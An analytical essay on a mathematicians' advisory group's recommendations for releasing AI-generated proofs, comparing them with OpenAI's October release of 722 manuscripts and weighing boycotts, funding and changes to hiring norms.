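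A mathematician who publishes a difficult proof may spend months giving talks and answering questions about it. The argument for payment is that a lab can't do this work if nobody there understands its proof, so it should pay for other people's time. Otherwise, the lab would get the publicity and leave the remaining work to mathematicians. Cohn called his essay on the subject *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, after the programmers' term for the repairs that hastily written code will need later.

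The group's wording goes further by holding the lab responsible for "ensuring" that understanding will follow, which no lab can do. If no expert wants to spend a year on a particular proof, the lab can offer money, but under the third principle it may not direct anyone to do the work. The sensible reading is that the lab owes mathematicians the means to understand its results, whether or not they succeed.

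There are good reasons to keep labs from directing the work. A lab would want people to explain its own model's proof, starting with its most famous results. A specialist might prefer to accept the theorem as true and look for a better proof, as Moshkovitz's remark about a more natural code suggests, or might care only about one lemma. The Komlós papers followed several different approaches. OpenAI's choice of "shepherds" for its results of 26 October is harder to reconcile with this principle, because the company chose the experts who organized the work, although it didn't dictate their recommendations.

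Harvard CMSA recommended lasting partnerships between universities, industry and government, as long as the mathematics community guides them. Quanta Magazine reported that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Paul Erdős's problems, has changed the site to draw attention to why statements are true, after AI users had treated the problems as a scoreboard.

### Who gets the money

Alonso's short Spanish review of the recommendations, *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»* (2026), gives grants and conferences as examples of what the labs would fund. The group also mentions work on citations and exposition that current models can't do well enough.

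As a hypothetical example, suppose two specialists need a year to understand one hard proof, at a cost of $150,000 each. The combined $300,000 is 300 times the upper end of Leech and colleagues' rough estimate of the computing cost of an average October result. Fifty such proofs would cost $15 million, which OpenAI could easily afford.

Finding the specialists would be harder. Few people know enough to read the Unique Games proof, and paying them to read it takes them away from other research. In a draft plan for the Netherlands, *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, Brune and van Erven (2026) borrow Tao's description of a change from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance", in which digesting and explaining results becomes central to the profession. If that is right, labs would do more good by funding the training of new specialists than by bidding for existing ones. Harvard CMSA likewise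 put training and funding for students and early-career mathematicians among its top recommendations.

AGMAI would leave the choice of projects to existing nonprofits, which already have procedures for distributing money. A new foundation would take time to set up, and the nine members would face conflicts of interest if they awarded grants to colleagues. Direct payment by a lab would be worse, because a postdoc who found that a celebrated AI proof mostly repackaged an old paper might hesitate to publish that finding if the lab was about to decide whether to fund a second year of salary.

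Using nonprofits doesn't remove every conflict of interest. Four of the nine members hold posts at research institutes that could plausibly receive such money: De Lellis and Witten at the Institute for Advanced Study, Srivastava at the Simons Institute and Tillmann at the Isaac Newton Institute. Nothing suggests that this influenced the advice, but those members should stay out of any decision about where the money goes. A lab could also reward or punish an institution by changing the size of next year's gift. Labs would have less of this influence if several of them paid into a common fund for five years at a time.

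On 6 October, OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to fund workshops, conferences and special programs on understanding major AI results. It gave no amount and didn't say who would choose the topics or the participants.

### Access to the models

The recommendations end with comments on access to powerful models. Alonso summarizes them as a call for equitable access, so that science doesn't split into a hierarchy. In Capucci's summary, the labs would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to frontier models than by what they are doing now.

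Moshkovitz got her first clear account of part of the Unique Games proof from Astra. If experts need a strong model to read a proof that another model wrote, people without access to one can neither find such proofs nor read them. An OpenAI employee could presumably ask the internal model that wrote the proof further questions, but almost nobody else can.

Equitable access could mean that a lab lets anyone buy the same subscription, but a price that a department in Zurich can easily afford may be out of reach for one in Nairobi. Free accounts for every mathematician would fix that for released models but would not give them access to internal ones. The Leiden Declaration instead proposed investment in public computing infrastructure to "level the playing field" with the big technology companies, according to Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*.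 That would make mathematicians less dependent on any one lab's goodwill, but it would cost far more and take years.

Wider access would also produce more proofs, and thousands of mathematicians with a model as strong as OpenAI's could easily outpace the October release. But many of them would have chosen their problems and would have a reason to understand the answers, which is probably why the group prefers wider access to bulk releases by a company. OpenAI has said it is working to release the internal model responsibly. In September it wrote that responsible deployment of such capabilities matters beyond mathematics because discoveries may have a wide range of applications.

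### The request to stop

The group opens its recommendations by asking labs "to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models". It seems to mean models that outsiders can't use, since the preceding sentences describe models that "remain inaccessible to the broader scientific community". On that reading, a lab could comply by either stopping the tests or letting outsiders use the model. Read literally, the request would also cover ChatGPT, which OpenAI owns but anyone can use.

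In the same document, the group asks labs to release their results as soon as possible. This is consistent with the first request because it applies to labs that ignore that request. Philosophers call this a contrary-to-duty obligation. For example, you shouldn't hit a parked car, but if you do, you should leave a note. The group says it wrote its recommendations with the labs' current practice in mind, and that ideally labs wouldn't test such problems at all. OpenAI also already had a large backlog in September, and stopping new tests wouldn't have helped the people working on problems that its model had already solved.

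The two requests conflict in practice. By explaining how to release results well, the group gave labs a way to look responsible while continuing a practice it opposes. The payments, if labs make them, could discourage that practice, since a lab that has to fund years of study for each major result may hesitate to produce hundreds.

The request to stop is the group's first preference, and OpenAI ignored it, but AHM overstates its role by calling it the "central premise" of the group's position. The request isn't among the three principles, and the rest of the advice, such as which files should accompany a Lean proof, makes sense without it.

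When OpenAI published the October results, it said it was important to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics and other sciences because it wants to give scientists state-of-the-art tools and is working to release the model. This reasoning has some merit, since a company should know what a model can do before releasing it, and open problems are a good test because the model can't have memorized the answers.

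But the argument doesn't justify testing on such a scale. If OpenAI had tried a random 400 of its roughly 4,000 problems and solved the same 9%, the margin of error would have been about 3 percentage points, which is precise enough for most decisions about a release. Mathematicians could also supply problems they have solved but not yet published. The argument does support some testing on internal models, which the group could accept without accepting a mass attempt on the whole field's open problems.

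András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, objects to holding AI back from open problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he argues that mathematicians should preserve the human ability to understand and explore mathematics, but shouldn't keep problems unsolved merely to protect a familiar way of working. He imagines cancer researchers who could find a cure in weeks with AI but decline because they value the slow process of running experiments. He argues that either the problems mathematicians study have no value to the public, or excluding AI from them goes against the public good. He also expects solved problems to lead to deeper questions, as they always have.

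Juhász criticizes proposals to ban AI from mathematics or reserve certain problems for people, and deliberately names no one. The group's request is narrower and would mostly cause delay, since mathematicians could use AI on any problem once they had access to the model. A year's delay to the Unique Games proof would have done the public very little harm, whereas people die when a cancer drug is delayed by a year. Patients also benefit from a drug without knowing how it works, but most theorems help the public only through people who understand them well enough to build on them. Even some of the new algorithms are valuable mainly for their ideas. Aaronson notes that OpenAI's model found a way to multiply n-digit numbers in less than n log n steps, a barrier since the 1960s, but it only lowers the exponent on the logarithm from 1 to about 0.9999999999999. That change is too small to make any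 computer noticeably faster.

Juhász's argument is more convincing when a model writes a proof that people can check and read, which is the case he describes. He thinks others can then study and generalize the proof and its new techniques. The Komlós proof fits this description fairly well, because mathematicians simplified it and found new proofs. If most AI proofs turn out like that, the group's request to stop will be hard to defend on grounds of understanding, and its case will depend more on unequal access and on what happens to students.

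## How OpenAI's October release compares with the recommendations

On 6 October 2026, a week after the group published its recommendations, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from the internal model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. The group's first task had been to advise on this release. OpenAI refused the group's first request, which was to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, and only partly met most of the others.

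### What OpenAI released

OpenAI groups the manuscripts into 372 result families, each consisting of a main result and its related papers, consequences and alternative proofs. A family contains about two manuscripts on average. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The Navier–Stokes proof had needed some 10,000 agents and, according to TechSpot, millions of dollars of computing.

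OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%, according to Leech and colleagues. In the release, they count 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models rank as most important in mathematics. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, single exceptions that disprove a general claim. A counterexample is often fairly quick to check, because a reader only has to confirm that it has the claimed properties. Most of the release consists of general proofs, which usually take longer to check.

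The most celebrated result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. Mathematicians had long known that the real parts lie between 0 and 1, but they could rule out only a thin region near each edge, which narrows as the imaginary part grows. In a 199-page paper, OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, and by symmetry no nontrivial zero has one below 1/8. The standard estimate for the number of primes below x is therefore off by at most roughly x^(7/8). There are about 5 × 10^77 primes below 10^80, and the error in the estimate is at most about 10^70. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error is at most about 10^40. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers, whom TechSpot quotes, wrote that a human author would get "an instant Fields Medal" for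 the result.

This result isn't typical of the release. OpenAI didn't obtain it by its standard procedure, and a person edited the paper to make it easier to read. Constantin mentions one other exception, a proof of the Hodge conjecture for a special class of shapes called CM abelian varieties. The Hodge conjecture is also a Millennium problem.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error, and 14 others had needed repairs by 10 October. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in research at this level. The 17 manuscripts are only 2.4% of the release, but that figure is a minimum because readers had had just four days to look for mistakes. One of the withdrawn papers, which Retraction Watch links to, has the date 18 September in its folder name. OpenAI apparently had it for more than two weeks without noticing the error, then withdrew it a day after publishing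 it, which is a good argument for releasing results quickly.

Errors can also spread within a bulk release, as the sign error did, because some of the papers depend on others. For example, the paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, relies on two other results in the release. If each of the three papers independently had a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be about 86%.

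### The comparison

| What the group asked for | Verdict | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Not met | Said it would continue |
| Release significant results as soon as possible | Met | Published 15 days after announcing its backlog |
| Cite the papers that introduced the ideas | Partly met | Cited earlier work, but unevenly |
| Write up each proof as an ordinary paper | Partly met | Released papers, some of them close to unreadable |
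| Use a repository that no AI lab controls | Not met | Used its own GitHub repository |
| Provide permanent identifiers, a record of changes and, ideally, comments | Partly met | Kept old versions and gave citation details |
| Don't use results as marketing | Partly met | Wrote a sober announcement, but gave the cost in hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Name the model | Not met | Called it an "internal frontier model" |
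| Publish the prompts and a reasoning summary for each result | Not met | Did so for ten results |
| Give the time and cost for each result | Partly met | Gave an average |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible and state how much is formalized | Partly met | Provided Lean proofs for about 42% of the papers |
| Count the failures and explain the choice of problems | Partly met | Gave the approximate number of problems tried |
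| Fund the work of understanding the results | Partly met | Promised workshops, without a sum or date |

OpenAI had a week to act on the written recommendations, although it was consulting the group before they came out. A week is too short to set up a public archive or rewrite 722 papers properly, but OpenAI could have met some of the other requests in an afternoon.

### The model, the prompts and the cost

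OpenAI said the model was the one behind the Navier–Stokes proof but gave no name or version. It began training the model on 28 August, and some folder names include October dates, so the results may come from more than one version. If OpenAI releases the model, outsiders trying to reproduce a result will need to know which version produced it.

Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the 372 proofs, the same ten that come with reasoning summaries. OpenAI mentioned the summaries in its announcement but not the prompts. The advisory group had asked for both with every result.

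Lack of time doesn't explain this well. If nearly every paper came from a single prompt, OpenAI needed to publish only about one prompt per paper, and many of the prompts may have been almost identical. It must also have had computing figures for the individual results to calculate an average. OpenAI may have wanted to keep its prompting methods from competitors, though it gives no reason in the announcement.

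The average covers only successful attempts. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate a cost of $100 to $1,000 a result. If that is right and failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each of the 372 families cost OpenAI between about $1,100 and $11,000, which is still very cheap for a research paper.

### The failed problems

Reporting the figure of about 4,000 attempts was an improvement on OpenAI's earlier practice. When the company published ten results in August, Willison (2026) pointed out that it gave the cost of each solution but didn't say how many other problems it had spent money on without solving.

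The 9% success rate counts special cases and other partial results as successes. If 63% of the 372 problems have full solutions, the model fully solved about 234, or roughly 6% of those it tried.

The group also wanted to know how many of the failed problems were as hard as the solved ones, and how OpenAI had chosen them. OpenAI covered neither point in its announcement, which refers readers to statistics in the repository. Without that information, someone choosing a thesis topic can't tell from the 6% success rate whether the model solves a few problems of every kind, or most problems in a few areas and almost none elsewhere.

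A list of the unsolved problems would help more, though the group asked only for a number. A student could learn from the list that the model had already failed on a possible topic, which might make the topic more attractive.

### Writing and citations

The group wanted labs to do the literature search and the rewriting themselves rather than leave them to mathematicians. For many papers, OpenAI left much of this work to its readers. Chaim Goodman-Strauss, of the Museum of Mathematics in New York, read a paper about a three-dimensional shape whose copies can fill space but never in a fully repeating pattern. He told Quanta Magazine that it contained novel ideas but was "unnecessarily difficult to read" and nowhere near publishable. He guessed that the rest of the release was much the same.

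An algebraic topologist complained to the magazine that mathematicians now had to either check everything OpenAI produced or concede that it had proved all these conjectures. Others were more positive, including Jeremy Avigad, director of the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics, who thought the release clearly included major advances. Both views can be right, because a paper can contain an important new idea and still take a specialist weeks to decipher.

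These experts read a small part of a very large release, so they can't show that most of the papers are bad. But OpenAI more or less conceded the point when it promised to improve the citations, exposition and presentation in future releases. It also had little time to polish the latest papers, since the folder for the one on Hilbert's tenth problem is dated the day of the release.

There is less evidence on citations. Dana Moshkovitz found many of the citations in the Unique Games paper irrelevant, but nobody has published a systematic check. Specialists could do one fairly easily by taking 50 of the papers at random, listing the earlier work each one should cite, and counting how much of it is missing.

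### Formal proofs

Quanta Magazine reported on 9 October that OpenAI claimed formal verification for about 42% of the papers, a share that was still rising. That is about 300 of the 719 papers left after the withdrawals. Of all the recommendations, OpenAI did the most visible work on formal verification. The company also warned that some results without a formal proof could have issues, and promised to fix them quickly.

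The group wanted labs to state clearly how much of each paper they had formalized, and the 42% may be too high. Johan Commelin, director of the Mathlib Initiative, which maintains Lean's main library, told the magazine that some of the Lean theorems appear weaker than the claims in the papers, or cover only part of them. He hadn't confirmed this himself. If a paper claims a result in every dimension, for instance, and the Lean code proves it only in dimension three, the paper should count as partly formalized. A few Lean statements also had technical problems, which were easy to fix.

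The zeta-function theorem is better supported. Its formal statement is short and uses a standard definition, and someone outside OpenAI repeated the Lean check.

### The repository

OpenAI put everything in a GitHub repository under its own account. It keeps every earlier version public, and each paper includes a citation for other authors to use. These measures cover part of what the group wanted from an archive, but OpenAI still controls the collection.

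OpenAI wrote that it was still exploring "community-hosted alternatives" that would meet the group's guidelines, so it evidently knew that its own repository did not. In the meantime, it could have deposited copies in a public archive such as CERN's Zenodo, which accepts almost any kind of file and gives each deposit a permanent identifier.

Discussion of the papers was also scattered. Lean users reported the technical problems in their own chat forum, while others posted reactions on X or blogs. A mathematician who opens one of the papers a year from now may not know that somebody found a problem with it in the first week.

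### Marketing and money

OpenAI was fairly restrained in announcing the release. It didn't name any theorems, although it had one that Kontorovich considered worth a Fields Medal. But it measured the computing in hours of ChatGPT Pro, a product it sells, and said it was working to release the model. Its timing had been worse in September, before the group issued its recommendations. On September 21 it announced that it had solved more than 100 problems, and the next day it launched two new models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna.

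The promise to fund workshops, conferences and special programs is harder to judge, because OpenAI wrote only that it would share more "in the near future". AGMAI had recommended that existing nonprofits decide what to support, but OpenAI didn't say whether they would.

### Following, drawing on and citing advice

OpenAI wrote that it had "drawn on" the group's advice to inform how it released the results. This is a more modest claim than the one TechSpot attributed to it, that it had followed the group's publication recommendations. A company follows advice when it does what its advisers ask because they asked, but it can draw on advice by taking only the parts it likes. It can also cite its advisers to make its own decisions look more trustworthy, whether or not they influenced those decisions.

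The release in August, before the group existed, helps to show what OpenAI would have done anyway.

| | August release | October release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Results | 10 | 372 result families |
| Lean proofs | For all ten | For about 42% of the papers |
| Computing | Less than $2,000 per result | Three hours of ChatGPT Pro on average |
| Failed attempts | No figure | About 4,000 problems tried in total |
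| Correctness | OpenAI took responsibility | OpenAI warned of possible errors in papers without Lean proofs |

OpenAI had already formalized its proofs in August and explained why it didn't claim human authorship for them. The repository also contained two kinds of file that the group later asked for, which noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes. One is a set of challenges for Comparator, the program that checks a Lean proof against a separate statement. The other, formalization.yaml, lists the twelve main results with their Lean names and the axioms they use, so a skeptic can read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The group therefore can't take much credit for OpenAI's use of Lean.

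The count of attempted problems is the part of the release that OpenAI is most likely to have included because the group asked. But Leech and colleagues mention a success rate of 45% from an earlier announcement, so OpenAI may already have been willing to report failures. The ten reasoning summaries and the promise of funding also look like responses to the recommendations, though OpenAI hasn't said which parts of the release it changed on the group's advice.

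"Drawing on" is a fair description, then. OpenAI was willing to do extra work and promise money, but much less willing to give up control or explain how it got its results, so it kept the papers in its own repository, withheld most of the prompts and went on testing its model.

OpenAI also cited the group for credibility. It mentioned the group and the Institute for Advanced Study near the top of its announcement. Further down, it argued that it was important to keep evaluating internal models on mathematics, without mentioning that the group had asked it to stop. It linked to the recommendations, which begin with that request, but someone who read only the announcement would probably think the group approved of the whole effort.

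The next day, AHM (the Association for Human Mathematics) made a stronger accusation, writing that by ignoring the "central premise" of the group's position, OpenAI had shown "total disregard for the norms of scientific research". OpenAI did refuse the group's request, and its model seems to have kept working on such problems afterwards. The folder for the zeta-function paper is dated 30 September, one day after the recommendations came out, though this may only be when OpenAI finished the write-up. But "total disregard" is wrong, because OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for about 300 papers, reported how many problems it had tried, and withdrew three faulty manuscripts within a day. AHM would have had a better case if it had accused OpenAI of using the group's name without telling readers about the group's main objection.

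The group responded more mildly. Constantin reports that its members called the release "the beginning, not the completion" of the work. They also warned that research on internal models could create a "two-tier system" in which other mathematicians can't keep up with the labs. The group could better protect its reputation by publishing its own assessment of how well OpenAI followed each recommendation after every release, so that nobody had to rely on OpenAI's account of how it used the advice.

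### From late October to December

OpenAI announced its next three results on 26 October, and this time it involved outside experts before publication. This was an improvement on releasing 722 papers at once, but it delayed publication of the Yang–Mills proof. The group objected to the delay because it wanted significant results released as soon as possible, which OpenAI had done better in early October.

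The Yang–Mills proof was an early test of OpenAI's promise of better citations. The committee that examined it found that OpenAI's first submission didn't properly credit the earlier work behind the construction. The proof was for half of a Millennium problem, so OpenAI had good reason to be careful. If it missed important sources there, it probably missed them in less prominent papers too.

OpenAI also changed how it described its manuscripts. A few days after the October release, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto suggested treating them as something like "raw data", Quanta Magazine reported, and by 26 October OpenAI was calling them "a form of raw research data". This is more honest than presenting them as finished papers. But relabelling the manuscripts doesn't make the proofs easier to read, and the group had asked for proofs written as ordinary papers, with friendly introductions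 and precise statements.

The local smoothing proof, one of the three results, appeared the same way as the earlier papers, so OpenAI had not yet adopted a community repository for its new work. The Yang–Mills committee, rather than OpenAI, published the material for one important proof. The advisory group wanted this kind of independence from OpenAI, although a different set of advisers brought it about.

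### Other labs

The group offers its advice to other AI labs too, but in September OpenAI's backlog was the only task that AGMAI listed.

Anthropic went further than OpenAI on one of the recommendations before the group existed. In July, two months before the recommendations came out, it published an account of how its Claude Mythos Preview model had found weaknesses in cryptographic systems. Willison notes that Anthropic put the cost at $100,000 and quoted some of the prompts, including one with the words "not looking for low hanging fruit". This is much easier to do for a single project than for 372 result families, but it shows that a lab can disclose prompts and costs for work on an unreleased model.

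## Whether mathematicians should advise AI companies

In October OpenAI took some of the group's advice but rejected its first request, so supporters and opponents of the group can both cite OpenAI's response. The day after the group announced itself, Hairer wrote that whatever it advised would "necessarily upset a sizable fraction of the maths community", and he gave four reasons for joining anyway.

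### Hairer's four reasons

First, AI labs had been ignoring scholarly standards, and now one of them was asking how to do better. Hairer thinks mathematicians who refused to answer could hardly go on complaining, even if the lab hadn't asked in good faith.

Hairer's argument assumes that OpenAI needed an answer, but much of one was already online. The Leiden Declaration had covered citation and peer review in June. On 9 September, Peter Woit's *A Modest Proposal* (2026) asked OpenAI to document how it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, including which agents, training data and prompts it had used, and when. A mathematician could in good conscience have sent OpenAI both texts, declined to do more, and continued to complain. But neither text dealt with the release of a hundred proofs that nobody understands, so Hairer's argument has some force there.

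Hairer's second reason is that AI has already changed mathematics, and refusing on principle to talk to the labs would mean ignoring that change. But mathematicians can refuse to advise the labs without ignoring them. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) refuses to work with AI companies, but it criticizes them in public and tries to change how journals and departments treat AI. Hairer is right that the labs control some matters. Only OpenAI can publish its prompts or list its unreleased results, so mathematicians who want either have to persuade the company, embarrass it, or get a legislature to compel it.

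Third, Hairer thinks a refusal would have given OpenAI easy publicity, because the company could have portrayed mathematicians as "out of touch luddites". But OpenAI also gained publicity from the group's cooperation, so this is a reason to cooperate only if refusing would have been worse. That's doubtful, because twenty-five Fields Medalists had just published their objections, and thousands of colleagues had signed them. The mathematicians OpenAI first approached had also turned down its proposed board, and nobody has reported that the company mocked them, though they softened the refusal by offering an alternative.

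The last reason is the open letter, which ends with a call for the companies, among others, to address the problems urgently. Hairer had signed it and felt it would be hypocritical to "chicken out" when a chance came to set up a channel to the companies. This is a good reason for Hairer, but it doesn't apply to Gowers, who joined the group without having signed. Signing also doesn't oblige every signatory to give advice. Someone who signed because they wanted companies to leave open problems alone can consistently refuse to help release the solutions.

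All four reasons mainly concern how mathematicians would look, to themselves or to others, if they refused, and none gives much basis for expecting OpenAI to listen.

### Advice to a company that may not want it

Jérôme Buzzi raises this problem in a comment under Hairer's post, where he says that AI companies could simply have hired academics. In his view, the companies lacked the will to meet academic standards, not the knowledge.

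The October release partly supports him. By then the group had told OpenAI to publish its prompts with every result, which would have taken little effort, but the company did so for only ten. But a company's employees don't all want the same thing. OpenAI's own mathematicians may have wanted more time to fix the citations, and a public document from nine well-known colleagues would have strengthened their case inside the company, though nobody outside OpenAI knows whether that happened.

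A second objection is that advisers without power lend the company legitimacy and get little in return. AHM raised this objection in October, and OpenAI's selective use of the group's name gives it some support.

However, only people who have joined as advisers can later withdraw their support. In June 2022 Axon, the company that makes Tasers, announced plans for a drone armed with one, although most of its AI ethics board had voted against even a limited trial. Within days, Axon had paused the project and nine of the board's 12 members had resigned. The nine mathematicians could likewise threaten to stop advising a lab. The threat would be more credible if they said in advance what would make them leave, such as a second bulk release without prompts.

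Buzzi also asked whether mathematicians would do better to organize themselves and study the new tools. Some members of the group do this as well as advise companies. Harvard CMSA's *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI* (2026) lists Melanie Matchett Wood as one of four organizers of a meeting on 17 and 18 September, and Ravi Vakil among its 24 participants. They discussed how doctoral programs should change, and the advisory group announced itself three days later. The first recommendations took only eight days to write, but advising will take more time if the group has to respond to a large release every month.

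### The Association for Human Mathematics

Many of the mathematicians who reject cooperation have joined the Association for Human Mathematics (2026), which announced itself on 12 September, the day after the open letter. Junior and senior mathematicians run it together. Its main aim is to defend mathematics and the people who work in it "from the jaws of AI companies". It charges no dues and is setting up working groups, the main ones on teaching, hiring and journal policies.

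Membership is public and open to anyone in mathematical research from graduate students upward. Every member commits not to work with AI companies and not to publish mathematical texts generated by AI, including referee reports and lecture notes. Members may also commit to doing research without AI models.

Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l'IA d'OpenAI* (2026) counted 1,008 AHM members on 21 October, 200 more than AHM had listed earlier that month. Of the 1,008, 654 had made the optional commitment. The commitments leave the other 354 free to use AI in their research and to pay OpenAI for a subscription. AHM therefore mainly opposes the companies and AI-written texts, and lets each member decide whether to use AI in research.

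In its October statement, AHM urged mathematicians in general, not just its members, to stop working with OpenAI. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," it wrote, and it rejected OpenAI's view that the release advances the subject. That rejection is hard to accept, since the release includes a striking theorem about the Riemann zeta function. AHM's objection that mathematicians did not ask for the work is stronger, because OpenAI chose the problems and the people working on them had no say.

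The statement doesn't mention the group's members, but its call for a boycott plainly covers them. It also covers the specialists who help OpenAI check and explain its proofs, and a boycott by these specialists would affect the company more than one by the group's members.

### Whether a boycott could work

A boycott can change what OpenAI does only if the company needs something that mathematicians can withhold. Early in August, tasmin, a doctoral student at Caltech, wrote in *Mathematicians need to act* that companies need mathematicians to check their proofs and write-ups, use their free subscriptions, work for them, and lend their products prestige. So tasmin told colleagues not to take jobs, internships, gifts or unpaid checking work from AI companies, and compared a boycott to a union that keeps its bargaining power by discouraging strikebreakers.

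Two months later, part of this list looked out of date. Lean had checked about 300 of OpenAI's October papers, and nearly every paper had come from a single prompt, so the company needs much less help producing and checking proofs than tasmin thought. It still needs experts to explain why a result matters and to check that a formal theorem matches the intended claim, as the Yang–Mills committee did when it found that OpenAI's original test theorem was too weak.

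But that committee had only five members. Suppose 50 people in the world can judge a certain proof and 45 of them join a boycott. OpenAI can still form a committee from the other five. A factory union has an easier task, because a factory can't run with a tenth of its workers. The boycott could even make the checking worse, if the remaining five are those least inclined to criticize the company.

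Commenters under Woit's post disagreed about whether mathematicians have any other leverage. One, signing as S, wrote, "We simply have no leverage over them", arguing that a boycott of AI by every academic in the world would only modestly reduce the companies' income. Another replied that AI companies make their money by selling a tool that helps other people build things, and that customers may not trust a company with their own work if it rushes to compete with anyone it hears is close to a success.

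Events in September fit the second view better. The open letter cost OpenAI almost nothing in sales, yet the company responded by proposing an advisory board, apparently because it cared what mathematicians said about it. If so, public criticism gave the group its opportunity, and the group benefits when other mathematicians stay angry. OpenAI has more reason to listen to nine advisers if the alternative is a thousand people calling for a boycott.

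A boycott would do the public little harm in the short run, because few people outside mathematics would notice if experts took longer to explain these proofs. tasmin cites an argument by Marcel Goh, a doctoral student at McGill, that a doctor who could diagnose twice as many patients with AI, and more accurately, ought to use it, but an artist designing a website has no clear duty to. Both tasmin and Goh think most mathematicians are closer to the artist. The boycott would harm mathematicians more, since they would have a harder time learning from proofs that OpenAI will publish anyway.

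tasmin expects OpenAI to carry on whatever mathematicians do, and therefore wants them to gain political power and campaign for regulation. A law could require a lab to disclose its prompts or count its failures. Neither a boycott nor an advisory group can do that.

### What OpenAI would have done without the group

The group's value depends on what would have happened if the nine had said no. OpenAI was already publishing mathematics and talking to mathematicians. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* dates the earlier release of ten results to 1 August and notes that three of the problems came from Paul Erdős. The Inquirer (2026) reported that in that month top mathematicians met at OpenAI's San Francisco offices to discuss what would be left for human experts.

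OpenAI proposed its own board in September and recruited five experts for the Yang–Mills proof in October. So if the nine had refused, it would most likely have found other advisers, whose advice might well have stayed private. It would probably still have released the backlog in the autumn, with many Lean proofs and few prompts, since it had already formalized all ten of its August results.

The timing without the group is harder to guess. OpenAI published the results 15 days after it announced them. It might otherwise have put everything online on 21 September, which would have been better for a student working on one of the problems, or released one famous theorem a week for publicity, which would have been worse.

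The group's clearest effect was to publish a list of standards that OpenAI then cited as a source for its release. Others had made some of the same requests. Woit, for example, asked for the prompts 12 days before the group existed, and later praised its recommendations. But OpenAI had never claimed to draw on Woit's blog post, so critics couldn't embarrass the company by comparing its release with the post.

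Outsiders don't have the evidence to tell how much else the group changed. The best way to find out would be to compare OpenAI's release plan from before it first spoke to the members with the plan it carried out, both of which the company could easily publish. Without those plans, outsiders can look for steps OpenAI took that only the group had asked for, because it is unlikely to have taken those by chance.

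One possible example is the choice of who distributes OpenAI's money. The group wanted existing nonprofits to do it. On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026), a large private funder of mathematics, announced $15 million in initiatives to help mathematicians deal with AI, and Actu Alt Plus reports that OpenAI finances a program there. This fits the advice better than OpenAI's vague promise of 6 October. But it came only 16 days after the recommendations, and partnerships of this size usually take longer to arrange, so the talks may have started earlier. OpenAI might also have chosen the foundation without the advice, since it is an obvious place to give money for mathematics.

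At $150,000 a year each, $15 million would pay 100 specialists for one year, and 100 is not many for 372 result families. AHM's members have also promised not to give AI companies labor or publicity, and a member who took a grant to explain an OpenAI proof would arguably give the company both, even if the grant came from a nonprofit.

Comparing OpenAI with other labs would also help. As an invented example, suppose that OpenAI met three of ten standards before the group existed and six a year later, while Google, which hadn't asked for advice, went from three to five. General pressure would then probably account for two of OpenAI's three improvements and the group for only one. This comparison could understate the group's influence, because Google can also read what the group recommends.

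### Rules that mathematicians make themselves

Mathematicians can also change their own rules without any company's consent. The Harvard summit on 22 and 23 October was an attempt to do this, and one of its five working groups dealt with collaboration between academia and AI labs.

Much of the resulting report concerns hiring and credit. Harvard CMSA says mathematicians will have to stop valuing the first proof of a result most, especially when AI tools can produce the argument with little work. Departments should also credit independent proofs and partial progress that overlap with AI-generated work. This would help people like the two MIT students whose theorem OpenAI overtook in October. The advisory group can ask labs to be more considerate, but hiring committees can decide not to penalize candidates whose work was overtaken by a model.

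The summit also suggested that, for now, departments could accept research statements that don't mention future plans. tasmin's essay mentions an idea for a proof that would take a person three to six months to write up. tasmin estimated that a leading AI model could do it for about $200. An applicant who describes such an idea to 50 hiring committees risks having someone else use AI to finish the proof first.

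The summit was much friendlier to the labs than AHM. Harvard CMSA wants universities to build internship pipelines with industry and other sectors, offer joint appointments, and create "a more porous boundary" with those sectors. It says collaborations should put people first, particularly trainees. The summit also wanted to preserve ways of contributing to mathematics that don't depend on AI tools. AHM could support preserving these but not the internships. Both bodies want to change hiring, though, and they could probably agree on much of that while disagreeing about OpenAI.

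These rules also have limits. Nobody elected the 32 participants, and departments can ignore the rules. More importantly, hiring and journal rules bind mathematicians, not AI labs. OpenAI published its October papers without submitting them to a journal, so a stricter journal policy wouldn't have affected the release.

Wider consultation gives rules more authority but takes time. The Leiden Declaration took eight months, including extensive consultation, according to Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*. A similar process that began on 21 September 2026 would end in late May 2027. OpenAI's model had solved more than 100 problems within 24 days of starting training. For urgent questions about a particular release, a small group that can answer in eight days is more useful, even if it represents fewer people.

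tasmin proposed letting each field decide for itself. If 60% of the mathematicians in a field want to use AI on its most famous conjecture, they go ahead, and the rest accept the result. This treats a famous problem a bit like a shared telescope. It would give researchers the say that AHM complains they lack, but a company that wasn't part of the agreement could still solve the conjecture the next day.

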